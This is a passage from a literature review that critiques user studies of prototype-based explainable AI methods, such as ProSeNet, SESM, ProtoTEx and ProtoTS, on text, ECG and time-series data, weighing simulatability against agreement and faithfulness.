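Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are, like LIME, methods that highlight influential words.

The published sample questionnaire makes the 90% much less impressive. It shows a review that calls a film the best Korean film of 2002, followed by five matched reviews, each labeled positive. Participants could reproduce the model's output by counting the labels. Random prototypes carry random labels, which probably explains why people did worse than chance with them.

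The comparison with LIME isn't like for like either. In the sample questionnaires, participants shown highlighted words judge the review's sentiment, whereas those shown prototypes judge what the model decided. The lead on film reviews is also only 2.7 percentage points, or about four judgements out of 150.

Proto-lm also uses its most accurate models for the study and doesn't describe balancing the examples by whether the model was right. When a model is right more than nine times out of ten, anyone who can recognise a positive review will usually predict its output correctly. The study shows that people can follow an explanation to the conclusion it points to, but it provides little evidence about whether they could predict the model's output on a new review.

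### Learning the task from prototypes

Prototypes can also teach people to do the classification themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three people who had no training in reading ECGs. Their average accuracy in classifying heartbeats was 54.3% without help, 61.0% with ProSeNet's 30 prototypes, and 69.1% with example segments chosen by SESM's eight selectors.

The participants' reasoning suggests why SESM's segments helped. Participants began with the selectors that most clearly indicated a single type of heartbeat. One selector marked small bumps between two major peaks, which are typical of a normal beat. Another marked an abnormal rise just after a major peak, and a third marked a plateau followed by a sudden drop. A beginner can look for these shapes in a new signal. ProSeNet shows whole heartbeats, so people have to work out for themselves which features matter.

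With three participants, though, one quick learner could account for much of the difference. If the same three people used both sets of prototypes, as the shared starting accuracy suggests, what they learned from one set may have helped them with the other. The paper doesn't report the order of the sets or how many heartbeats the participants classified.

The study also can't separate understanding the model from understanding heartbeats. SESM classifies about 98% of beats correctly, so someone who has learned to read an ECG will predict its output well on ordinary test data without knowing how it works. Only the beats SESM gets wrong can distinguish the two kinds of knowledge, which is why Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that their model was wrong on half of them.

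Showing people a model's prototypes can make them less accurate at a task when the model is wrong. ProtoTEx asked people to identify propaganda themselves, then recalculated the results for different levels of model accuracy by selecting which items to count. Without any examples, people were right 59% of the time. With the prototypes' examples and the model's prediction, they were right 84% of the time when the model was always right, but only 26% when it was always wrong. The examples alone still lowered people's accuracy to 38% in cases where the model was wrong.

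Prototypes can persuade people of a wrong answer. A model retrieves cases that support its prediction, and someone who sees five propaganda examples beside an innocent sentence may start to see propaganda in it. Even when the model was right half the time, people did worse with its examples than with none.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly moved away from text, and their designs vary widely. *ProtoTS* (2025) uses prototypes to forecast time series. In its study, 24 users saw a forecast with an explanation and answered questions about the inputs, such as which season the day probably belonged to. They were right 77% of the time with ProtoTS, compared with 64% and 62% with two other interpretable forecasting models. They also gave ProtoTS a usability score of 73 out of 100, compared with 30 and 39 for the other models.

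That is the reverse of a simulatability test, because the users knew the output and inferred the input. The result shows that users can tell from the prototypes which conditions a forecast reflects. A user who can recognise a summer forecast may still be unable to say what the model would predict for an unusually cold summer day.

*INSIGHTS* (2026) tested whether people could recognise a time-series model's general behaviour from a selection of examples. Participants identified the behaviour correctly 68% of the time with examples chosen by ProtoDash, an established method for picking representative cases, and 77% of the time with examples chosen by the new INSIGHTS method. Guessing would have given 33%. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, 103 participants).

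These examples summarize a finished model and play no part in its predictions. People still learned a lot from them, so some of the benefit of prototypes may come simply from seeing good examples of what a model does. To show that built-in prototypes offer more, researchers would have to compare them with equally well-chosen examples from an ordinary model.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lacks such a comparison. It studied a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw prototype images, while another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures but did not raise their overall confidence.

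Better predictions without extra confidence are a good outcome, because an explanation that makes people more confident in a failing system would be dangerous. The paper says its design isolates the contribution of prototypes. But the group without prototypes saw no images, so the benefit could have come from seeing any pictures of the car in different situations. Showing that group random images from the same simulations would have been a better control.

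*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study of heat maps, offers a useful design for future studies. After passing a comprehension check, participants predict which class an AI will assign to a curve. They learn the AI's actual answer after each prediction during training, but get no feedback during the test. They also describe in their own words what pattern they think the AI uses. In a study of prototypes, such descriptions could show whether people had learned the features that the encoder responds to or had found their own way of classifying the inputs.

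### What agreement can and can't establish

Arguments for prototypes often start with how people think. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper on explaining models of tabular data, argues that people naturally judge a case by its resemblance to a typical one. Doctors, for example, compare patients with mental pictures of how a disease usually presents. The paper adds that people trust an explanation to the extent that it fits their existing ideas.

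If that is right, prototypes will tend to be plausible. But people would trust a match between two complaints about slow service even if the encoder had relied on their exclamation marks. The model would still pass an agreement study, because the study compares participants' choices with the model's and doesn't test what the model's choices were based on.

In ProSeNet's editing experiment, agreement rose from 61.8% to 68.2% after the researchers changed the prototypes. The model calculated its output as the same kind of weighted sum before and after the change, and its explanation described that sum equally well. If the rise was real, the explanations became more plausible but described the model's last step no more faithfully than before.

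A match that people judge poor can still be faithful to the model's computation. Few people would pair a sentence about a sticky table with one about an inexperienced server, but ProtoryNet did, and its LSTM received that pairing as input.

Prediction studies come closer to testing faithfulness because participants have to predict the model's behaviour correctly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to explanations that language models write about themselves. It mentions the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, but treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, which seems the safer reading. Rudin's imagined explanation of re-arrest predictions would let people reproduce most of the outputs even though it is wrong about the role of race. A faithful explanation can also fail a prediction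 test because it is too long to remember.

Agreement between people and a prototype model still matters, because people can apply a resemblance to new cases only if they can see it. Researchers could make the test more demanding by changing one property of a review at a time. If adding exclamation marks changes the model's match but not the one people choose, the model is using a kind of similarity that its users don't share.
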